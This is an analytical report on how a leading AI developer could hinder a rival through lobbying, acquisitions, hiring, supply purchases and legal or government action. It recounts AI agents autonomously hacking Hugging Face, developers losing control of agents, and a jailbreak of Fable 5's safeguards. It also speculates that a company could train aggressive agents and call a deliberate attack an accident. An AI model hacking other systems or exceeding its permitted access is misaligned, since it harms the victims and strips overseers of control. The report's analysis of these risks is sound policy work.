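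The committees had already become more cautious by then. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (The Intercept, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races. Brockman also backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

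A campaign can backfire if voters know that an AI company is behind it. Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "just kryptonite for a campaign" in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). This gives A a reason to hide its role. Sledge found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

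The committees were fighting over rules for the whole industry, and there is no sign that either side seriously weakened a competing developer. They also didn't need a lead in AI to run their campaigns. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so Public First's entire spending on the elections equaled about seven hours of that revenue. If A can easily afford such a campaign, B can probably afford to respond with its own.

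### A campaign to get a model suspended

Suppose A and B are American companies and B has just released a model almost as good as A's. A's researchers find a reliable way around the new model's safeguards, and A wants the government to suspend it.

A could publish the evidence or give it to an independent research group. Companies already accuse competitors in public. In September, Anthropic accused competitors of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

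Journalists might then report the flaw, people who already dislike B might sign petitions, and legislators might write to the regulator. A's models could help at every stage by finding more flaws, drafting complaints and answering B's replies. Some customers might leave, but B can keep selling the model until officials with the legal power to suspend sales decide to.

Those officials would probably want their own tests, and B might fix the flaw before they finished. B's customers, perhaps including government departments, would object to losing the model. B's lobbyists may have known the officials for years, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

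A's chance of success depends heavily on the officials, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the campaign has a 50% chance of getting them to consider the complaint seriously, they then have a 20% chance of ordering a suspension, and the order has a 25% chance of lasting three months. A's chance of getting a three-month suspension is then 2.5%. If brilliant propaganda raises the chance of serious consideration to 90%, A's overall chance is still only 4.5%. If the propaganda is ordinary but the officials already want to act, so that their chance of ordering a suspension is 60%, A's overall chance is 7.5%.

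A three-month suspension would cost a company with OpenAI's revenue of about $70 billion a year at most $17.5 billion, and less if it could keep selling an older model. The loss might frighten investors enough to cause lasting harm. But unless the order also covered training, B could spend those months building its next model.

American officials might be easier to convince if B were a Chinese developer of open-weight models. But they could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and B could keep selling its services in China. A foreign government would be very unlikely to suspend its national project because A complained.

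A would also put its own model at risk. That model is more capable than B's and may have similar weaknesses, so B would ask the officials to test it too. If the officials suspended both models, a third developer would get the customers.

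## Buying rivals, their staff and their supplies

Developer A could also pay to get rid of developer B as a competitor, by buying the company, hiring the people B can't do without, or buying up the chips and memory B needs. Buying the company is mostly an option between companies in the same country, because a government can block a foreign takeover of a leading AI developer, and national projects are not for sale. Both companies and governments can also hire staff and buy up supplies across borders.

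### How a technical lead becomes money

The developer with the best model attracts paying customers, and investors bid up its shares because they expect its revenue to grow. A high share price lets it buy other companies with its own shares and makes lenders more willing to finance it. Anthropic is a clear recent example. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as in the same period of 2025.

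Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which works out to a valuation of about $1.7 trillion. After the sale, the company had $237 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. Anthropic has borrowed little of its money so far, but Dario Amodei said he hoped it would use debt in future.

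OpenAI has found it harder than Anthropic to turn good models into money. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and a loss of $567 million, according to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. In October, OpenAI put its annual revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The lower figure raises its compute commitments from eleven to fifteen times its annual revenue.

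OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled back its plans after AI shares fell. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that the whole round might reach $20 billion.

A technical lead can explain only part of this difference. OpenAI matched Anthropic's best cyber result within weeks in April, but its revenue did not catch up. Landymore thinks Anthropic did better because it sold coding tools to companies, while OpenAI concentrated on consumers. Money lasts longer than a technical lead. If A is ahead for three months and sells shares then, it still has the cash after B catches up.

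### What a frontier rival would cost

Anthropic could not buy OpenAI with cash. The table compares the $237 billion Anthropic has with OpenAI's latest valuation and the prices of four smaller deals. Groq designs chips and Scale AI supplies training data.

| Target | Price | Compared with Anthropic's cash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 5.3 times as much |
| Cursor | $60 billion | 25% |
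| Groq (licence and staff) | $20 billion | 8% |
| Scale AI (49%) | $14.3 billion | 6% |
| Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | 5% |

Anthropic could offer its own shares instead. If it were worth $1.7 trillion and paid OpenAI's valuation in shares, OpenAI's owners would end up with about 42% of the combined company. If they demanded 30% more, as sellers often do, they would get about 49%. That would be a merger of near equals, and OpenAI's owners would have to agree to it.

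Anthropic could afford to buy the smaller suppliers, but it has committed several times its cash to compute, so buying them would leave less money for chips. It could also afford some smaller developers of large models, such as Mistral, the leading French one, which investors valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025. But buying a developer that is far behind would not hinder a rival that is seven weeks behind.

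B might become cheaper if something frightened its investors. OpenAI's planned valuation fell by $150 billion in a couple of months without any attack. But it would have to fall by another trillion dollars before Anthropic could buy the company with cash, and whatever frightened OpenAI's investors would probably lower Anthropic's share price too.

### Bids and purchases since 2025

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board rejected the offer within days. Musk was already suing OpenAI, and in April OpenAI countersued, calling the offer a "sham bid" intended to harm a competitor.

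The bid could have hurt OpenAI even if Musk never expected to win. OpenAI was restructuring and had to settle how much its nonprofit should receive for giving up control. A high offer could delay the restructuring or make it more expensive for OpenAI's other investors. Musk's lawyers said the offer was serious and that he would withdraw it if OpenAI remained a charity. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed OpenAI's claim to proceed without deciding what Musk had intended.

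OpenAI agreed to raise up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation the month after it rejected the bid, and it finished restructuring in October. If the bid slowed OpenAI at all, the delay was far too short to cripple it.

Meta's deal with Scale AI harmed Scale AI more than it harmed Meta's competitors. Scale AI organised people to label and write training data for many leading developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Customers worried that Meta might learn what they were working on. Google, the largest customer, reportedly decided to move its work elsewhere, and OpenAI, which had already been reducing its orders, stopped using Scale AI. In July Scale AI cut 14% of its staff.

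The departing customers took their work to other data suppliers, which competed for it, so Meta deprived its rivals of a supplier they could replace. There is no public evidence that Meta intended this, and it probably wanted to hire Wang and his colleagues more than it wanted their customers to leave.

SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with its competitors in AI. According to Europa Press' *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026), SpaceX secured the right in April to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for their work together. It announced the purchase on 16 June and completed it on 14 August, paying entirely in shares. The two companies had already released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

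Cursor had been an important way for other developers' models to reach customers, so SpaceX could have tried to block those models. Instead, OpenAI threatened to withdraw its models and then changed its mind. SpaceX earns revenue from offering competitors' models, and programmers can easily switch to another tool if Cursor removes the models they prefer.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises the same question about a platform that many more developers use. The $12.93 billion price includes about $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to keep its staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Nvidia has promised that the platform will stay open to everyone's models and that users will not need Nvidia's chips.

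The US Department of Justice has asked how Nvidia might use Hugging Face to harm its rivals, and whether buying the company would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and the board reinstated him later that month. After his resignation, Pragya's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date for the purchase.

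Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the frontier developers, so it has less reason than A would to cripple one of them. If an owner did make Hugging Face worse for one developer, that developer could put its models on its own website. It would lose some convenience and visibility, but it could train models as well as before.

### Hiring the team

A can sometimes get most of what it wants from a company without buying it, by paying to license its technology and hiring its founders and best researchers. The company still exists and its investors get their money, but it has lost the people who made it a competitor.

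In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, a developer that had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build frontier models. Microsoft also reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier and turned to selling services to businesses. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion, and Character.AI then largely gave up training its own large models.

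In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, days after OpenAI's attempt to buy the company collapsed. The largest deal of this kind came in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers. Tom's Hardware reports in *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* that the price was $20 billion and that Groq's chief executive also moved to Nvidia.

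Inflection is the closest example of a developer crippled with money alone, but it was small and had few paying customers, and its founders wanted to leave. A large developer has thousands of staff and can raise their pay to keep them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At that price, hiring a hundred people would cost $10 billion, or 4% of Anthropic's cash. Meta did hire several prominent OpenAI researchers that summer, but OpenAI continued to release leading models.

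B could try to stop its staff from leaving, but it has few legal means of doing so. California, where many of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. B can still sue over trade secrets, meaning valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential.

xAI tried this against OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired its staff in order to get confidential information, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that she saw no misconduct by OpenAI in the complaint, only eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026)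 quotes her remark that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself".

xAI's second version concentrated on one former engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it on 15 June without allowing another attempt. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning.

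Lin ruled only on what xAI had alleged, so secrets may still have left the company. The ruling suggests that A can hire a group of B's researchers fairly safely if it never asks them to bring anything from B. The case also took nine months, which is longer than most leads between American developers.

### Buying a project in order to close it

A might buy a smaller competitor and shut down its work. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma call this a killer acquisition. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), they measured how often it happens in the drug industry by following more than 16,000 drug projects and comparing what happened to them after a change of owner.

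Some buyers already had a drug, finished or in development, that treated the same disease in the same way. Projects bought by those companies were almost a quarter less likely to continue than projects bought by companies with no such overlap. The paper assumes that buyers always ended some overlapping projects and treated the rest, which were the majority, normally. On that assumption, almost a quarter of overlapping deals were killer acquisitions. A little under a quarter of all deals overlapped, so killer acquisitions made up about 5% of the total. The paper's full range is 5.3% to 7.4%.

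The researchers could not observe the buyers' motives directly, so they looked for indirect signs. Buyers were more likely to end a project when they faced little competition and their own patent had many years left, which is when a new rival would cost them most. Deals between companies with overlapping products also clustered just below the size at which American companies must notify the authorities.

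The percentage itself does not carry over to AI. A drug project is tied to a particular compound, usually a patented one, so its owner can keep everyone else from developing it. If A closed B's project, B's researchers could take what they know to another company or start a new one, as several OpenAI employees did when they left to found Anthropic. A could also use B's chips and staff, so it would be more likely to absorb them and retire B's products than to shut everything down.

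The incentive does carry over. A gains most from removing a competitor whose product closely resembles its own, and it has a reason to act while the competitor is too small to interest the authorities. Killer acquisitions are therefore more useful against a small company that could become the next B than against B itself.

### Raising rivals' costs

The third use of money is to make B's supplies scarce or expensive. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that tries to ruin a competitor with low prices loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor has to charge more or sell less, and the company can profit immediately.

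A company can gain by raising its rivals' costs even if its own costs rise too. Salop and Scheffman's example is an industry-wide wage agreement. Higher wages raise costs for every employer, but more for those that rely on many workers than for those that rely on machines. In the simplest case, the company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own cost per unit.

Suppose memory accounts for a tenth of the cost of B's new data centres and A's purchases double the price of memory. B's costs go up by 10%, so the same budget buys about 9% less computing power. If B's progress also slowed by 9%, A's lead would grow by a little under three days a month. That estimate overstates A's gain, because B could keep using the machines it already has. A would also have to pay the higher price unless it had agreed a lower one in advance.

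B is in greater danger if it cannot get memory at all, because a new data centre is useless without it. Cutting B off would be foreclosure, which means denying a competitor something it needs to compete. But A would have to keep B away from every supplier, and B could outbid phone and laptop makers for memory.

OpenAI's memory agreements are the nearest real case. On 1 October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips. OpenAI's demand could reach 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month, which press reports estimated at up to 40% of world output. Memory prices then rose steeply, and in December 2025 the third large producer, Micron, said it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply bigger customers.

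Some commentators suspected that OpenAI wanted to deprive its competitors of memory, but the agreements do not show this. A developer planning very large data centres would need a lot of memory anyway, and a letter of intent is not a firm order. The agreements were also not the only cause of the shortage, because other developers and cloud companies were buying more memory too, and memory makers had been slow to build factories after losing money in 2023.

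If OpenAI meant to hold back its competitors, it had little success. A year later Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI and, according to Asianet Newsable, had a purchase contract with Micron. Buyers of laptops and phones seem to have suffered more than frontier developers did.

A could try to influence its suppliers by making them part-owners. Micron, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale in November, alongside Google and Microsoft. But together the seven bought less than 2% of the company. TSMC would lose far more by turning away Anthropic's competitors than it could gain from its small share of Anthropic's profits.

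American law gives B little protection against a competitor that merely buys a lot. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), a case about sawmills bidding for logs, the Supreme Court held that the victim must show that the buyer paid so much that it sold its own products at a loss, and was dangerously likely to recover the money later. Several AI developers are losing money for ordinary reasons, so B would find it hard to prove that memory purchases caused the buyer's losses.

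### Merger control and the length of a lead

Merger control is the law under which authorities can review and block acquisitions. A review has up to four steps.

1. The companies work out whether the deal is large enough to notify. In the United States most purchases above about $134 million qualified in 2026. The EU looks mainly at the companies' revenue, so it can miss a valuable developer that sells very little. In Britain notification is voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open an investigation itself.
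2. The authority makes a first review. In the United States and the EU, the companies must not combine while it does so. The CMA can order them to stay separate.
3. If the authority has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth review and demands internal documents and data.
4. It allows the deal, accepts promises that remove the problem, or tries to stop it. American authorities have to persuade a court, whereas the European Commission and the CMA can prohibit a deal themselves, subject to appeal.

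| | First review | In-depth review |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | No fixed limit; often about a year in all |
| EU | 25 working days (5 weeks) | 90 to 125 working days (4 to 6 months) |
| Britain | 40 working days (8 weeks) | 24 to 32 weeks (6 to 7 months) |

These are the usual legal periods, and the companies often spend months in talks with European and British officials before they begin. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's review of the year, also reports that lawmakers and authorities are rewriting the notification rules, and that the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years.

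If A agreed to buy B, a close competitor, the deal would almost certainly face an in-depth review and might take a year or more to close. Leads between American companies usually last about three months, so A's would probably be over before it owned B. A could still complete the purchase, because that takes money rather than a lead. But until the deal closes, B has to keep competing and A cannot lawfully give it orders.

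Buying suppliers can be much faster. SpaceX completed the Cursor deal 59 days after announcing it, despite the high price. Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to take at least four months, and perhaps ten.

Licence-and-hire deals are even faster, since the researchers can change jobs within days. Regulators may still review them. The CMA decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it. In the United States, the Department of Justice has examined Nvidia's conduct since the Groq deal, including whether it offered more AI chips to customers who also bought Groq's. An authority that steps in afterwards can impose conditions or fines, but it can't order researchers to return to their old employer.

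Even a deal that fails could hold B back. Purchase agreements usually forbid the target to raise money or sign very large contracts without the buyer's consent, and some of the target's staff may leave rather than wait. The software company Adobe agreed to buy its competitor Figma for $20 billion in September 2022 and gave up 15 months later because of opposition from European and British regulators. Figma received a $1 billion fee from Adobe for the failed deal, recovered well and sold shares to the public in 2025. An AI developer might find 15 months of restrictions harder to survive, so it would have good reason to demand a larger fee and the freedom to keep buying compute.

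## What law enforcement and the leader's own government could do

Developer A may have to wait a year for permission to buy developer B. It could break into B's computers without that wait, but the people responsible could go to prison and the government could restrict A's best model. The danger to A is greatest when both companies are in one country, because the same police can interview the victim, search the attacker's offices and arrest its staff.

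### The criminal law on attacking a competitor

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers trade secret theft. Britain has the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In the EU, a 2013 directive sets how severe member states' hacking laws must be.

| Law | Offence | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Breaking in to obtain information for commercial gain | 5 years |
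| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally causing serious damage | 10 years, or life if it causes a death |
| Economic Espionage Act | Stealing trade secrets for another company | 10 years |
| Economic Espionage Act | Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government | 15 years |
| Computer Misuse Act | Deliberately impairing a computer | 10 years |
| Computer Misuse Act | Causing serious damage to the economy, national security or human welfare | 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
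| EU directive | An attack that causes serious damage | Each country decides, but at least 5 years |

Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes obtaining trade secrets for a foreign state punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The EU leaves criminal penalties for trade-secret theft to its member states.

American courts can also convict a company of crimes its employees commit at work, if the employees meant at least in part to benefit the company. For stealing trade secrets, the maximum fine is $5 million or three times what the secrets were worth to the company that stole them, whichever is more. If A stole B's methods and saved $1 billion in research, the fine could reach $3 billion.

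Losing equipment might hurt A more. A court that convicts someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must also order them to forfeit property they used in the crime. For an AI developer, that could include the chips that ran its agents, though it is unclear how much of a data centre a court would take. The EU directive allows countries to close a guilty company's sites or wind it up.

### When an AI agent does the hacking

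If A's executives tell AI agents to attack B, the executives are responsible, just as they would be with any other hacking tool. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and specifically mentions people who use AI agents to do so.

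An attack that nobody ordered would be harder to prosecute. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that developers designed their models to hack into other networks (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes reckless damage only if the attacker broke in intentionally, so careless supervision of an agent would probably not violate it.

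B would have an easier time suing A for negligence in a civil court. It would have to show that A owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused it a loss that the law recognises. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, expects lawyers to focus on the developer's conduct rather than the model. But *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* (McCabe) notes that courts have not yet fully tested how existing laws apply.

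Because of this uncertainty, A could attack B on purpose and claim that it had accidentally lost control of its agents. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A might not even need to order the attack. It could train agents to be aggressive, leave a gap in their test environment and put information about B where they would find it.

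Prosecutors would then have to prove intent from A's records, such as the agents' instructions, the behaviour A rewarded in training and messages from the staff monitoring the agents. An accident that damaged only A's closest competitor would look suspicious, but that would not be enough for a conviction.

### Companies that attacked competitors

In October 2015 a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, began flooding the network of Lonestar, a Liberian mobile operator, with junk traffic. A senior official at Lonestar's competitor Cellcom was paying him a monthly fee. By November 2016 the attacks were heavy enough to disrupt internet access across Liberia. British police arrested Kaye in February 2017, and a London court jailed him in January 2019. Lonestar survived, though it spent about $600,000 on its defences and lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue.

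Ticketmaster used its own staff to spy on CrowdSurge, a smaller ticket seller. It had hired a former CrowdSurge employee who still had passwords for that company's systems. From August 2013, Ticketmaster employees used the passwords to study CrowdSurge's business, hoping to win back artists from it. In December 2020 Ticketmaster agreed to pay a $10 million fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if it complied with the agreement for three years.

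By then its competitor, CrowdSurge, no longer sold tickets. It had merged with Songkick, which closed its ticketing business in 2017. The break-ins can't explain all of the closure, because Songkick also accused Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, of using their power over venues and artists to shut it out. Live Nation settled Songkick's lawsuit for $110 million in January 2018, so the civil case cost it eleven times as much as the criminal one and ended almost three years sooner.

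The table adds three people who took information from a competitor or an employer.

| Attacker | First known act | Result | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kaye | October 2015 | 32 months in prison, January 2019 | 39 |
| Chris Correa of the St. Louis Cardinals, who read the Houston Astros' scouting database | March 2013 | 46 months in prison, July 2016 | 40 |
| Linwei Ding, who copied Google's AI chip secrets | May 2022 | Conviction, January 2026 | 44 |
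| Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber | December 2015 | 18-month sentence, August 2020 | 56 |
| Ticketmaster | August 2013 | $10 million fine, December 2020 | 88 |

The fastest of these cases took 39 months from attack to sentence, thirteen times as long as a three-month lead. If capability doubled every four months, it would double almost ten times in that period. The table also leaves out attackers who were never caught.

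Courts can act sooner than this to limit the damage. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over Levandowski's files in February 2017, and by May a judge had barred him from working on the technology in dispute. But that was 17 months after he took the files, mostly because Waymo was slow to discover the theft. If A destroyed B's data, B would know at once and could ask for an order within days, though it would still need evidence that A was responsible.

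### The official response to the break-ins of 2026

Officials reacted quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but by early December no criminal charge or settlement had become public.

The FBI learned of the attack before OpenAI noticed it, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The FBI declined to comment in July, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). The FBI's director later called such autonomous attacks "the new frontier". The victim's testimony would also have been unhelpful to prosecutors. In CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

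In October the Department of Justice set up a Super Intelligence Task Force that includes the FBI. Its targets include companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that prosecutors should notify the task force before filing AI-related charges if it asks them to. This could make prosecutions more consistent. It also gives a few senior officials an early chance to object to a prosecution.

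In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI demanding answers about the Hugging Face breach (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A congressional inquiry can embarrass a company and force it to produce documents, but cannot punish it for hacking.

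The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)). Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that the FTC plans to compel executives to testify and wants information from METR, which helped investigate the July attack. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, rejects the idea that the tool is to blame when it does what someone told it to do. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

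State governments have gone further. In August a group of states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could test responsibly, and Alabama opened an investigation. By November Delaware was investigating too, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general has unusual power over OpenAI because she supervises the charity that controls it.

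California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 128 days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The state says OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. The complaint also covers other incidents, including one in June when OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

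California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant only $200,000, although a court could count far more if it treated every misled customer as a separate violation. OpenAI faces a more serious threat from the state's request that a judge change how the company operates and take any profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A private lawsuit from September also asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says that case has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

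These cases concern an accident that OpenAI itself disclosed. If A had attacked on purpose and denied it, investigators would have taken longer to identify A, but would have had much stronger grounds for criminal charges once they did.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government can restrict a model much faster than the courts can act. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

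The department used its power over exports, which also covers sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the United States had used export controls in this way.

The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the same standard would stop nearly all new models from every developer.

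Anthropic later tested the reported technique on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If the company's tests are right, the order did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

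The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to assign staff to work with officials and to give them earlier access to its models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). DW reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

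Critics noticed that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had in effect triggered a ban on a product of Anthropic, which Amazon part-owns (IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026)). Amazon also develops its own models. Anthropic has not accused it of bad faith, and Amazon stood to lose money from the ban. Still, the case shows that a competitor's evidence can get a leading model taken off the market within three days of its release if officials are already worried. The suspension did Anthropic no obvious lasting harm, since the company sold shares to the public five months later at about twice its May valuation.

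### Vetting, purchasing and compute

The June executive order also created a way for the government to examine new models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough in cyber operations to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

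This would do little to stop A from attacking B, because A could refuse to take part or never release the model it used for the attack. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where the government and AI companies find software flaws and coordinate the fixes. That might help B more, since any flaws A was keeping secret could be fixed sooner.

Governments can also stop buying from a developer. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly that year. Losing government work seems to matter less to a company with so many private customers than losing permission to sell a model would.

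Restricting A's compute would put more pressure on it, because A can't replace compute quickly. American export rules have already stopped Zhipu AI from renting advanced chips. At home, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put defence orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. The government could reserve chips for its own projects and make A wait. A would probably sue if officials used the law mainly to punish it.

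### A government that takes the leader's side

If B is foreign, A's government may want the attack to succeed, and the simplest way to help is to do nothing. American prosecutors can decline to bring a case. A president can also pardon federal crimes, as President Trump did for Levandowski in January 2021, before Levandowski had served any of his sentence. But without a pardon, a later administration could still prosecute, and a pardon does not cover crimes under state or foreign law.

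A would be safer with legal authority for the attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A company might qualify if it worked under an agency's direction, but not if it attacked on its own initiative. Congress could go further by issuing letters of marque, the licences that once allowed private ships to attack foreign ones. A 2025 bill proposed to revive them for use against cybercriminals.

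For a secret campaign that the government directs, the president has two main routes.

- **Covert action.** The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security, and must inform the intelligence committees in Congress. The finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any American statute.
- **Military cyber operations.** Congress has allowed the armed forces to carry out secret operations in foreign networks, including in peacetime. A 2018 law specifically allows them to disrupt Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean cyber campaigns against Americans. Crippling a Chinese AI developer would be hard to justify under that law unless the developer had taken part in such a campaign.

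Presidential orders also bar American intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a competitive advantage. A president could change this rule without asking Congress. In Britain, the foreign secretary can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be illegal. A leading Chinese developer might have less choice about helping its government, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work.

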